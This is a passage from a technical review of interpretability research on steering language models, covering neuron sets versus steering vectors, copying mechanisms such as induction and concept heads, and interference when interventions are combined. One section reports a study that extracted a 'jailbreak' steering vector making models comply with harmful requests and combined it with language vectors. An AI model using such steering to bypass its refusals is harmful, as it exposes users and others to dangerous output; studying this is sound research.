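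In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than sparse autoencoder features and difference-in-means vectors. The second result is more surprising, since a difference-in-means vector uses labels marking which texts contain the concept. It also reverses the ranking in CLaS-Bench, where difference in means came first. However, the two studies steer towards different things. Language affects almost every word a model writes, and an average over millions of tokens captures it well. A narrower concept may appear in only a few words of each text, so the average can include much that is unrelated. The size of any advantage also depends on testing each method at its own best strength, because a good direction can perform poorly if the vector is slightly too weak or too strong.

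Shafran and colleagues also found that features with related meanings share some combinations of neurons. These features look like a common component with different neurons added for each concept, though the overlap alone doesn't establish that the shared neurons have the same function in each feature.

### Side effects

A method can look better simply because its developers used a stronger intervention and did not measure the damage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends measuring three things over a range of strengths: the target behaviour, behaviours that should stay the same, and general ability. It also describes a 2025 comparison in which instruction following got steadily worse as strength increased, for every steering method tested.

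*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured 11 kinds of side effect in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, and no method of steering activations offered a clearly better trade-off than prompting. The methods ranked differently on different side effects, so an average can hide the damage that matters for a particular use. Methods that involve no optimisation usually had worse trade-offs. Difference-in-means vectors involve no optimisation but DSI does, which is another reason not to attribute DSI's advantage over function vectors to its use of individual coordinates.

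CLaS-Bench penalises irrelevant answers, and AxBench scores fluency and instruction following as well as the presence of the concept. Neither compares neurons and vectors at strengths where they have equal effects on the target behaviour. Such a comparison would show whether changing fewer coordinates does less harm. In the free-text examples from DSI, shifting 32 of Qwen 3's 147,456 head coordinates was enough to destroy the answers, which suggests that changing fewer coordinates doesn't necessarily do less harm.

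| | Changing a neuron set | Adding a steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | Names individual neurons or head coordinates, often in many layers | Usually acts at one layer, but can change every coordinate of the stream there |
| Input dependence | A shift adds a constant vector in each layer. Fixed values and multipliers add a vector that depends on the prompt | Adds the same vector on every prompt, though later layers may respond to it differently |
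| Ease of extraction | Requires a score for every neuron, a cut-off and a value for each chosen neuron. DSI also requires right answers and an optimiser | Requires average activations from two groups of prompts, and a search for the best layer and strength |
| Set operations | Intersection, union and difference are simple to compute, but they don't supply the values for the neurons | Sums, differences and projections include the strengths, but there is no direct equivalent of an intersection |
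| Side effects | Loops and invented events in free text with DSI. Less accurate language control than a vector in CLaS-Bench, mainly in a few languages | Increase with strength. Strong vectors in early layers made answers incoherent in CLaS-Bench |

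## Copying as a shared capability

Researchers use "copying" for at least three behaviours, which the experiments so far have treated as one. A model can repeat exact tokens, as when it reproduces a password or a string of nonsense. It can express the same meaning in another form, as when it reads "house" and writes "maison". It can also wrongly repeat an answer from the worked examples, completing "bread → Bread, river → River, house →" with "River". Translation requires preserving meaning, but it may not use the mechanism for exact repetition at all. Repeating an earlier answer interferes with almost any task.

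### Induction heads

Exact repetition has a well-understood mechanism, which Elhage and colleagues described in two-layer transformers in 2021. Suppose that "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", appeared earlier in a text, and "w" has just appeared again. An attention head in an early layer has already written into each position a record of the token before it, so the position of the earlier "ax" contains a record of "w". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to a position whose record matches the current token. Here it attends to the earlier "ax" and raises that token's logit. At the next step it does the same for "wing".

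An induction head matches on tokens alone, so it can repeat nonsense as easily as English. It is harder to see how it could help with translation, where "pommes de terre" has to become "potatoes" and the tokens don't correspond one to one.

### Copying tokens and copying words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. (Feucht also led the later work on neurons for base-10 addition.) They studied OLMo-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama models. Each prompt contained random tokens, a name or phrase of several tokens, the same random tokens again, and then the first token of the name or phrase. In a corrupted version, they replaced the whole first half, so the name or phrase no longer appeared there.

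They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before the name, and patched it into the corrupted prompt. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the name's first two tokens, the head's concept copying score is

$$\text{concept copying} = \text{average of } \big[P(c_2 \mid \text{head patched}) - P(c_2)\big]$$

The model predicts $c_2$ one position after the patch. A head that fetches only the next token would supply $c_1$, so a head that raises the probability of $c_2$ probably carries information about the whole name. To find heads that copy single tokens, the researchers replaced the name with random tokens and measured how much the probability of the first random token rose.

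The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama 3 8B and negatively correlated in the other models. Token heads and concept heads also attended to different tokens. When the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads in Llama 2 7B attended to "window" and concept heads to "ane", the word's last token. But the concept scores were tiny. The top head in Llama 2 7B raised the probability of $c_2$ by only 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the next head. The ranking would be weak evidence without the ablations that followed.

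Feucht and colleagues gave the model a list of ten words and a parallel list with the last answer missing. The second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies, and one version used random tokens instead of words. They replaced the outputs of the top attention heads in each ranking with average values. The results for Llama 2 7B were roughly as follows.

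| Heads ablated | Copy nonsense | Copy English words | Capitalise | Translate, give synonyms or antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | fails | intact | intact | intact |
| Concept heads | intact | intact | intact | damaged |

If all these tasks shared one copying component, ablating it should have impaired every task, but neither set of heads has that effect. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use the other set, which makes word copying an OR circuit. Ablating both sets together would better test whether word copying needs them, since copying should then fail unless there is a third route.

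The text that models write without their token heads also suggests two routes. After the researchers ablated 32 of these heads, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a long sentence instead of copying it exactly, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and leaving out a phrase. Llama 3 8B turned a short Python loop into an equivalent, more compact expression. The other models' versions of the code were wrong or incomplete, so the paraphrases don't always preserve the meaning.

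The separation was less clear for single-token words, where copying the token and copying the word are nearly the same operation. It also varied by model. In Llama 3 8B, capitalising seemed to use both kinds of head. In Pythia, ablating token heads also damaged translation and synonyms, perhaps because Pythia had much less training than the other models and its two routes had not fully separated.

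In OLMo-2 7B, the shortest lists of top token heads and top concept heads overlapped more than in the Llama models, and ablating the concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. Some of its strongest concept heads had scored highly for token copying earlier in training, so they may have developed from token induction heads. The overlapping heads could be a shared component that copies whatever comes next, whether a token or a word. The ablations don't distinguish this from heads that do two unrelated jobs, because removing those would cause the same damage.

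### Swapping the word inside a translation

A patching experiment shows more directly what information the concept heads carry. Feucht and colleagues had a model translate a word such as "child" from Spanish into Italian and saved the concept heads' outputs at the last token. They then inserted these outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to write the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed the word but not the target language. Patching about 80 heads worked best.

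This follows the same logic as putting the activations for "cloud" into a prompt for capitalising "house". It is good evidence that the heads carry a word's meaning in a form that works for different translation directions.

Patching the heads behind function vectors from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one had the reverse effect, making Llama 2 7B write the original word in English. But the same patch from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not make the model switch to Italian. Concept patching worked least well on the French and German prompts, so neither pair of prompts shows both effects at full strength. The two groups of heads also overlap, since the top concept head in each Llama model is also its top function-vector head.

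### Neurons that copy the wrong answer

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) proposed that a small set of neurons makes models repeat answers from the worked examples, whatever the task. The results below come from the later version by Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026). They call a wrong answer a copying error if it also appears as an answer in the examples.

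To find the responsible neurons, they used a task that models often get wrong, counting the vowels in a word:

- dolphin → 2, beautiful → 5, octopus →

The right answer is 3. They built 400 prompts like this with two examples each, and made sure that the right answer never matched either example. They then applied integrated gradients to the gap between the probability of an example's answer, $y_i$, and that of the right answer, $\hat y$:

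$$\left|P(y_i) - P(\hat y)\right|$$

For each neuron, they added the scores for the two examples and averaged over 300 prompts after rescaling. A neuron that pushes the model towards a copied answer should score highly. But because the score uses an absolute value, a neuron that supports the right answer also gains score when an example's answer is less likely than the right one, since it widens the gap between them.

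They used the other 100 prompts to choose one layer of the model and a share of its neurons, from 1% to 10%, to switch off permanently. They then tested the pruned model on 18 other tasks without choosing new neurons. These are some of GPT-2 Small's accuracies before and after pruning, in per cent.

| Task | One example | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to upper case | 24, 53 | 96, 96 | 100, 100 |
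| Next letter of the alphabet | 2, 15 | 17, 55 | 46, 68 |
| Antonym | 6, 19 | 10, 29 | 11, 25 |
| Present to past tense | 10, 17 | 25, 38 | 28, 40 |
| First item of a list | 42, 42 | 62, 67 | 62, 65 |
| Country to capital | 11, 11 | 22, 22 | 25, 25 |

Pruning helped most when the model was small and had few examples. It rarely did much harm, though a few scores fell slightly. In three Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scores on a broader benchmark of in-context learning mostly rose by between one and five percentage points. Pruning random neurons usually had little effect, so the gains don't come simply from making the layer smaller. However, the random control had no separate search over layers and pruning rates.

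### Why removing neurons can help

Several mechanisms contribute to the same logits, and some raise the logit of the wrong answer. If the logit of "3" is 5.0 and the logit of "2" is 5.5, the model answers "2". If the copying neurons contribute 1.0 of that 5.5, removing them lowers the logit of "2" to 4.5, and the model answers "3" using an ability to count that it already had.

Such a component has negative necessity. With one example of converting a letter to upper case, OPT-350M scored 24% intact, 51% after Ali and colleagues pruned its copying neurons, and 23% after they pruned as many random ones. Li and Subramani's formula then gives

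$$\frac{0.23 - 0.51}{0.24} \approx -1.17$$

Many attribution methods rank neurons by the absolute size of their effect, so a neuron that interferes with both capitalising and translating could rank highly for both tasks. It would then appear in the intersection of the two neuron sets and look like part of a shared capability.

The name "copying neurons" may also overstate what these neurons do. After pruning, all three Llama models did slightly better on the benchmark's tests of exact copying, and Llama 3.1's score on retrieving facts from long texts fell only from 98.4% to 98.2%. So these neurons are not what lets the models repeat text. They seem to affect when a model repeats an answer, or perhaps something more general. The researchers list a pruned layer for eight transformers, and in three of them it was the first layer. A neuron there can affect how later layers process the prompt,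 but it comes too early to select between a finished count and a copied answer.

Some copying errors may also be coincidences. On vowel counting with four examples, 79% of Llama 3 8B's errors matched an answer in the prompt. If the four answers were all different and the model picked evenly among the seven wrong numbers from 1 to 8, 57% of errors would match by chance. With one example, about 14% would match by chance, but 84% did, which is much stronger evidence of copying.

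Pruning also improved task vectors. Ali and colleagues used Hendel and colleagues' method to extract vectors for plurals and capitals in OPT-2.7B and Bloom-560M, and vectors from the pruned models gave higher accuracy with one to four examples. They conclude that the pruned neurons had interfered with recognising the task. For instance, a vector from the intact model might also push the model towards the particular answers in its examples. However, any change that helps a model infer a task from few examples might improve its task vectors, even if the change has nothing to do with copying.

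Most of the pruned models predicted ordinary text about as well as before. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 12%. At least in that model, the pruned neurons affected more than copying.

### Seven neurons that copy a word from the context

One of the communities that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B supports correct copying. It has seven neurons in four of the layers from 23 to 27. In one example, a passage describes malware disguised as "Delta.exe" and ends with "should check the". The intact model predicts "Delta" next with near certainty. Without the seven neurons, its top prediction is "location", which fits the sentence but does not copy the file name.

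They tested every subset of the seven neurons, as they had for the "an" community, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those four layers switched off. With all seven active, the average divergence from the normal prediction was 0.05. Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised it to 7.37. By contrast, removing any single neuron from the "an" community had almost no effect. The same removal in layer 23 might do less damage in an intact model, where the other neurons in these layers could compensate.

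These neurons probably don't encode the copied word themselves, because their seven output vectors are too few to specify a different word on each prompt. Attention heads must copy the word from its earlier position, and the neurons may then strengthen its signal or suppress the alternatives.

Induction heads are the obvious candidates for fetching the word. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the community may work alongside them but did not test this. One could ablate the induction heads and see whether the seven neurons still become active, or patch a different word into the heads' outputs and see whether the model copies that word instead. The published examples don't include tasks where the model has to change the word it copies, so it's unknown whether the model uses this community when it translates or capitalises a word.

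### Choosing a language and preserving meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, split the translation of whole sentences into two subtasks: writing in the right language and preserving the source's meaning. They studied models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama families, translating in both directions between English and ten languages, ranging from French and Chinese to Swahili and Wolof.

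They began with a prompt containing five translated sentences and no instruction, and corrupted it in two ways. To find language heads, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages. To find translation heads, they replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then patched each head's average output from intact prompts into a corrupted prompt and measured how much more likely the correct next token became. Because a sentence has many tokens, they tested the position where predictions from the intact and corrupted prompts differed most.

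In Gemma 3 12B, only five to ten heads stood out for each subtask, less than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in every direction. The top 5% of heads on the two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.13, so each list shared about 23% of its heads with the other. The index is about five times what would be expected by chance, so the groups are mostly separate but not independent.

Lasnier and colleagues built steering vectors by averaging each head's output over prompts with examples, then added each vector at its head's own layer for every token the model generated. The test prompts contained only a source sentence, with no examples, instruction or named language. Steering about 1% of the heads from each group produced translations roughly as good as those from an explicit instruction, but steering only one group did not.

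They also ablated the top heads in prompts that did contain an instruction, with random heads as a control.

| Heads ablated | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and the model mixes languages within a sentence | Quality declines gradually, and the answer stays in English |
| Translation heads | Quality declines more gradually, with poor translations and repeats of the source | Quality drops sharply, but the answer stays in English |

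The damage from removing heads is specific, but it depends on what the model does by default. English is so dominant in training that a model can write it without language heads. The same default could explain why removing translation heads makes the model repeat English sentences. According to the lay summary of *Translation Heads*, this ablation usually produces fluent but inaccurate text, so repetition is only one way the model fails.

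Vectors for preserving meaning also transferred between translation directions. With a language vector for the desired target language, the researchers could take the meaning vector from almost any direction with little change in quality, except when the direction involved Wolof, which the models handle poorly. For the top translation head, average outputs from different directions mostly had cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9. For the top language head, similarities were high mainly when the directions shared a target language.

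This looks like a shared component for carrying meaning forward. The vector is an average over other sentences, so it can't contain the meaning of the sentence that the model is translating. It must make later layers preserve the source's meaning, which other components supply. The search was unlikely to find those components, because the intact and corrupted prompts end in the same source sentence. Liu and colleagues (2026) had separately identified heads that link each translated token to its source token. None of the ones they reported in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model were among the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found.

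### Copying inside a transformation

These studies isolated different things, and only some of them tested whether copying takes part in another task.

| Component | Kind of copying | Role in a task that changes the word |
|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Repeats exact tokens | Translation mostly survives without them, except in Pythia |
| Concept heads | Carries a word's meaning | Needed for translation, synonyms and antonyms |
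| Ali and colleagues' neurons | Promotes answers from the examples | Removing them often helps |
| Seven-neuron community | Repeats a word from the context | Not tested |
| Translation heads | Makes the model preserve a sentence's meaning | Needed for translation, but not tested on copying |

The concept heads are the closest example of a copying component that is also used in a transformation. Feucht and colleagues selected them for their effect on an exact copying task and found that they were also necessary for translation. The patching experiment showed what the heads contribute to translation. However, it patched only from one translation prompt to another, so the heads could still do something different in copying.

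The result affects how to interpret attempts to separate copying from translation. Distributed Sparse Interventions and the subtraction of a copying vector both start from a task in which the model repeats ordinary words, which it can do through either token copying or concept heads. If the copying neuron set or vector mostly captures token copying, removing it from translation will leave the concept heads' contribution in the part labelled as specific to translation.

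One more patch would help settle whether copying and translation share a computation. A researcher could save the concept heads' outputs while the model copies the English word "cloud", then insert them while it translates "house" into French. If the model wrote "nuage", the French for "cloud", the heads would be passing on a word's meaning in the same form in both tasks.

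## Interference when components are combined

Someone who has separated copying from capitalising will want to put them back together. Activating both parts should turn "house" into "House", but the two interventions can also strengthen or weaken each other. Interference measures how far their combined effect departs from the sum of their separate effects. Let $m$ be some measure of the output, such as the logit of "House", with subscripts for the interventions applied and $m_0$ for the unmodified model:

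$$\text{interference} = (m_{AB} - m_0) - (m_A - m_0) - (m_B - m_0) = m_{AB} - m_A - m_B + m_0$$

Suppose the logit is 1 in the unmodified model, 2 with the copying part activated and 3 with the case-changing part activated. If it is 4 with both activated, interference is zero, and each part adds the same amount whether or not the other is activated. If it is 7, interference is +3, as we would expect from an AND circuit. If it is 2.5, interference is −1.5, and the two parts cancel or duplicate each other to some extent.

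A positive value is desirable only if a higher $m$ is better. If $m$ counts repeated sentences, positive interference means that the two interventions together cause more repetition than their separate effects predict. A researcher therefore has to compute the formula for each target behaviour and for side effects.

The measured interference also depends on the scale. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and two interventions each raise the log-odds of the right one by exactly 2, whether or not the other is applied. There is then no interference in log-odds. But if the log-odds start at −4, the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 12% with either intervention and to 50% with both, so the interference is +28 points. If the log-odds start at 0, the interference is −28 points, because the probability can't exceed 100%.

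### Where interference comes from

Steering vectors can overlap. Take two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5:

$$u = (1,\ 0), \qquad v = (0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad u + v = (1.5,\ 0.87)$$

The sum of the two overlapping vectors pushes the model 1.5 units along each vector instead of the intended 1. The sum is 1.73 units long, compared with 1.41 for two perpendicular vectors. If adding a vector longer than 1.5 units made the model's answers incoherent, the overlapping pair would have this effect but the perpendicular pair would not.

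Orthogonalising removes the part of $v$ that lies along $u$:

$$v - 0.5u = (0,\ 0.87)$$

Adding what remains of $v$ to $u$ gives (1, 0.87), which pushes the model exactly 1 unit along $u$. The remainder has only 0.87 of $v$'s original length, but the push along $v$ is still 1.25 units because $u$ contributes 0.5. Orthogonalising therefore protects the behaviour whose vector the researcher leaves unchanged.

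Overlap alone gives zero interference under the formula. The vector $v$ pushes 0.5 units along $u$ when used alone, so if the behaviour grows in proportion to the push, the formula gives 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. Interference appears when the behaviour doesn't grow in proportion to the push. For example, if the behaviour reaches its maximum at a push of 1, the formula gives 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5.

Neuron sets can also conflict by requiring different values for the same neuron. If one task sets a neuron to 2 and another sets it to −1, the later instruction overwrites the earlier one, and an average of 0.5 may suit neither task. If both tasks set the neuron to 2, it ends at 2 rather than 4, so relative to a baseline of 0, its activation shows interference of 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. This can be an advantage if the neuron belongs to a shared component. Taking the union of two neuron sets activates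 shared copying neurons once, without the doubling that comes from adding two task vectors.

Later layers can also create interference between perpendicular vectors. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a roughly standard length. If the stream is (10, 0, 0) and a researcher adds (0, 5, 0), the second coordinate makes up 0.45 of the stream's length. Adding (0, 0, 10) as well lowers that share to 0.33, even though the two added vectors are perpendicular. Multiplications in later layers can also cause interference, as in Ernst and colleagues' $x^2$ example.

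Removing a linear overlap may therefore leave two behaviours connected. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 9B on documents about fictitious characters, each with two unrelated traits, such as a love of owls and a love of acacia trees. Steering the trained model towards owls made it favour acacias in up to 60% of answers. After they projected the acacia direction out of the owl vector, the model still favoured acacias in up to 70%. The results for the other two characters were similar, at 80% and 60%. These results show that a vector can trigger a behaviour without pointing along the direction extracted for it, although the training deliberately linked the traits and the figures come from the most effective layers and strengths.

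### Combining a language with a behaviour

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, asked whether simply adding the vectors can work if each is added at a suitable layer. They extracted difference-in-means vectors for answering in a given language, complying with harmful requests ("jailbreak") and being concise. They tested these in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 70 prompts per condition.

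The layers and strengths were chosen by testing each vector alone. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the language vector was added at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14. As in CLaS-Bench, the score was a harmonic mean, here of success on each target and the relevance of the answer.

Language and jailbreak vectors together scored higher on average than written instructions in all four models. Language and conciseness vectors together generally scored lower than instructions, and their scores varied more between languages. All three vectors together scored higher than instructions in every model, but their scores varied the most.

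Kang and colleagues link this pattern to geometry. All the vectors were nearly perpendicular, but the language and conciseness vectors had a slight positive similarity in later layers. In the larger Qwen model, adding the jailbreak vector reduced performance only for German and Russian, the languages whose vectors were most similar to it in late layers. The researchers call this preliminary support for the idea that vectors must be perpendicular to combine well.

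The comparison with instructions doesn't isolate that effect. Models often refuse harmful requests even when a prompt tells them to comply, so instructions are a weak baseline for jailbreaks. They are probably a much stronger baseline for conciseness, since a model can simply follow "Be concise". The similarity between language and conciseness was also higher for languages that need more tokens, and the conciseness score counts tokens. If the reference answers were in English, a short answer in such a language would score as less concise regardless of the vectors' effect.

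### Letting the strength depend on the context

The same research group reports much worse results for constant strengths in a larger experiment. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, paired nine languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as formal or informal and funny or serious. They tested all 126 pairs in nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. (Gurgurov also led the work on CLaS-Bench.)

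They added each vector at every layer. The constant-strength version used one strength per vector, chosen when that vector acted alone. The gated version computes a strength from the current residual stream:

$$\alpha_\ell = w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell$$

$w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are learned for each layer, while the steering direction stays fixed. If the model is already writing in German, the gate can weaken the German vector or reverse it.

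Gurgurov and colleagues tried training each gate alone, training both together with both interventions active, and freezing the first gate while training the second to work with it.

| Method | Average score on 126 pairs |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first frozen | 78.3 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |

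Joint training gains 17.7 points over separate training, and 13.5 of those points come from allowing one gate to adapt to the other. Part of the gain may be unrelated to interference, because the joint gates also train on texts that show both attributes, which are absent from the separate gates' training data.

The constant-strength score is compatible with Kang and colleagues' success, because they applied each vector at only one layer. When a vector is added at every layer, its effect can build up, and a strength chosen for one vector alone leaves little margin for adding another before the combined effect is too strong.

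A test of general knowledge in two Llama models allows a rough estimate of interference. Average accuracy was 70.7% without steering. It fell to 62.3% with one constant-strength vector and to 41.6% with two. If we treat 62.3% as typical of either vector alone, the formula gives

$$41.6 - 62.3 - 62.3 + 70.7 = -12.3$$

so two vectors together cost about 12 points more than their separate costs would predict. The same calculation for the gates gives 63.9 − 68.1 − 68.1 + 70.7 = −1.6. These are averages over different sets of behaviours, and joint training changes the gates, so neither number is an exact measurement. The large gap between them is still good evidence that adapting the strengths reduces side effects.

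Gurgurov and colleagues also report an "interference ratio", which measures how the vectors add up rather than how the model responds. It divides the length of the combined vector by the sum of the separate lengths, so a value near 1 means little cancellation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 0.74 for constant strengths and 0.79 for jointly trained gates. For comparison, two perpendicular vectors of equal length give 0.71, and two identical vectors give 1.

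After joint training, the two gates still tended to act at the same time. The average product of their strengths rose from 0.08 to 0.46, while the share of cases in which both had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. One gate often pushed forwards along its direction while the other pushed backwards along its own. The directions were nearly perpendicular throughout, so a small overlap between directions is not enough to make constant-strength addition work.

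### Four ways to combine writing styles

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared four ways of combining vectors for writing preferences, such as rhetorical questions, archaic language or emojis. They first chose a layer (16 or 20) and a strength for each vector alone, looking for the strongest expression of the trait that kept average coherence at 75 out of 100 or above. They then combined the vectors as follows:

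- "Different layers" adds each vector at its own layer and full strength. If two vectors share a layer, one moves down by one.
- "Orthogonalised" removes the second vector's component along the first, then adds both.
- "Tuned mean" averages the two vectors after multiplying each by its own strength.
- "Unit norm" rescales each vector to length 1, averages them and multiplies the result by one shared strength.

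The table shows the average expression of two traits steered together, then the coherence of the answers, both out of 100.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Different layers | 50, 41 | 53, 48 |
| Orthogonalised | 47, 37 | 57, 56 |
| Tuned mean | 45, 48 | 52, 65 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 37, 97 | 46, 95 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56, 76 | 49, 88 |

Steering more than one trait at once lowered trait expression by 16 to 40 points compared with steering one trait alone. With four traits, most methods produced no net expression on the writing tasks, and the judge often found the opposite of the requested style.

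The drop in expression equals interference only if each vector keeps its full strength in the combination and steering towards one trait alone does not affect the other. Splitting a strength $\alpha$ equally across $n$ perpendicular unit vectors breaks the first condition, because each trait receives a push of only $\alpha/n$. The total push has length $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, so going from two traits to four halves the push for each trait and shortens the total by 29%. This would explain why expression fell and coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added more traits with this method.

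The other methods' low coherence is also unsurprising. The tuning chose vectors so strong that the output was only just coherent with one applied, so adding two at full strength was likely to make it incoherent. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate the methods, because the orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods both become the different-layers method when two traits have different best layers.

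### Learning how to combine

Adding two steering vectors does not specify how the two behaviours should be combined. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, tried to train a model input that does. They first trained an artificial input token for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in French, using 50 to 70 words or writing in capitals, so that the model would respond to the token as it would to a written instruction. They then froze these tokens and trained one more, which is placed between two behaviour tokens and acts as "and".

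The "and" token was trained on pairs drawn from 11 behaviours, and the other four were held back. An answer from Qwen 3 8B counted as correct only if it met every constraint.

| Method | Pairs of familiar behaviours | Pairs with a held-back behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tokens with the learned "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour tokens without the "and" | 81.3% | 62.1% |
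| Summed steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The experiment can't establish that the summed vectors failed because of severe interference. According to Radevski and colleagues, earlier work found these vectors far weaker than instructions on such constraints, even when used singly. If each vector barely works alone, a near-zero score for the pair is only a small drop, so the measured interference is close to zero. The outputs were also mostly broken text, rated 1.1 out of 5 for quality.

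The comparison between the first and third rows is more informative because both use the same behaviour tokens. The learned "and" adds 15 points on pairs with a held-back behaviour, so part of the difficulty comes from combining behaviours. It also extends to three behaviours without further training, though accuracy on combinations with a held-back behaviour falls to 59.5%. Unlike a sum of vectors, the result depends on token order, and reordering three behaviours changed accuracy by more than 20 points on average.

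Training included a penalty that kept the "and" token perpendicular to the behaviour tokens. In a smaller Qwen model, the penalty raised accuracy on held-out behaviours from 55.2% to 70.8% when the token started as a copy of the ordinary word "and", but only from 66.9% to 69.1% when it started at zero. Doubling the penalty lowered accuracy to 63.9%. Here, keeping the tokens perpendicular helped mainly by stopping the "and" token from imitating a particular behaviour.

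### Countries and their capitals

Combining components worked best in an experiment with groups of sparse autoencoder features. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". They wanted to find a component for each and swap them independently in Gemma 2 2B.

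For each prompt, the researchers kept the five most active features at every token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, then treated each connected group as a component. Only two or three components per prompt had a large effect on the answer when ablated. For countries and translations, they kept the features that recurred across prompts, so the China component contains the features shared by questions about China's capital, currency and language.

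Ablating the component for the concept or relation in a prompt and amplifying another can change the model's answer. When the components for China and currency were swapped for those for Nigeria and language, the model answered a question about China's currency with "English" with a probability of 96%. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
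|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, there is no sign of interference. If the two changes succeeded independently, both would succeed in 0.96 × 0.93, or 89%, of cases. For translation, the same calculation predicts 74%, ten points more than Deng and colleagues observed. They got these results after choosing new strengths for the compound changes. With the strengths that worked best for single changes, compound success was 85% for countries and 59% for translation.

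Several features of the design probably helped. Ablating the old component before amplifying the new one stops the two from competing, whereas plain vector addition leaves the old one in place. The components also act at different depths, with most country components beginning in the first layer and the relation components concentrated in the last quarter to half of the model. Finally, the model already answers these questions by combining a country with a relation, so the intervention supplies new inputs to an existing computation. The model may have no similar computation for combining "funny" with "in Polish".

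The task was also narrow, covering ten countries and three facts about each, with short answers that the model always got right without intervention. The researchers picked the relevant components partly by hand and reported the strengths with the highest success rates. Gemma 2 9B gave similar results on countries, with 92% success for compound changes, but the researchers did not repeat the other tasks on that model.

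Combining components often failed on the verb task, which asked for a verb's synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter. Changing the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked, and changing it to capitalising worked 31% of the time. When the researchers swapped the verb in a capitalising prompt, the model usually wrote the new verb without a capital. They also tried to turn a request for the antonym of "break" into a request to capitalise "include". The model wrote "Exclude", a capitalised antonym of "include", so some of the old relation had survived and combined with the new one.

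The verb components were also less specific. Ablating them lowered accuracy to 73% on countries and 64% on translation, whereas ablating the country components left accuracy at 93% or higher on every task. The pattern is tentative because there were only three tasks, but components that damage other tasks when removed are poor candidates for combining without interference.

When Deng and colleagues ablated the Spanish component on a prompt asking for the Spanish word for "love", the model's most likely answer became "Love". Removing the capitalising component made "break" more likely than "Break". We would expect these results if the model does these tasks by copying a word and then changing it, though repetition may again be only its default.

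### What each remedy fixes

The remedies deal with different causes of interference, so none of them works in every case.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | Lets each vector act where it works best | The later vector still meets a stream that the earlier one has changed | A search for a layer and strength for each behaviour |
| Orthogonalising | Linear overlap at one layer | Nonlinear interactions and learned links between behaviours | Weakens one vector, and the result depends on which comes first |
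| Gating | Strengths that are wrong for the context | Separately trained gates still meet activations they did not see in training | Example texts and a gate for every behaviour and layer |
| Joint training | Lets each intervention adapt to the other | Combinations outside the training set | Training for each combination |

Applying the components at separate layers helped in Kang and colleagues' experiments but mostly produced incoherent text in Subbiah and colleagues'. The distance between the layers may matter. In their smallest model, Kang and colleagues left eight layers between the language and behaviour components, whereas Subbiah and colleagues used layers at most four apart and sometimes adjacent. Subbiah and colleagues' vectors were also stronger relative to what the model could tolerate.

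Orthogonalising takes little compute, but it removes little here because most of the vectors were already nearly perpendicular. It removes more of the second vector as the overlap grows, leaving 87% of its length at a cosine of 0.5 and 44% at 0.9. If the overlap is a shared component that the second task needs, that task then depends on the first vector to supply it.

Joint training has the best results but scales worst, because each combination would need its own gates, and fifteen behaviours form 105 pairs and 455 triples. The learned "and" token avoids this by training once for all combinations, but it is less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

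### Whether sparse neuron sets interfere less

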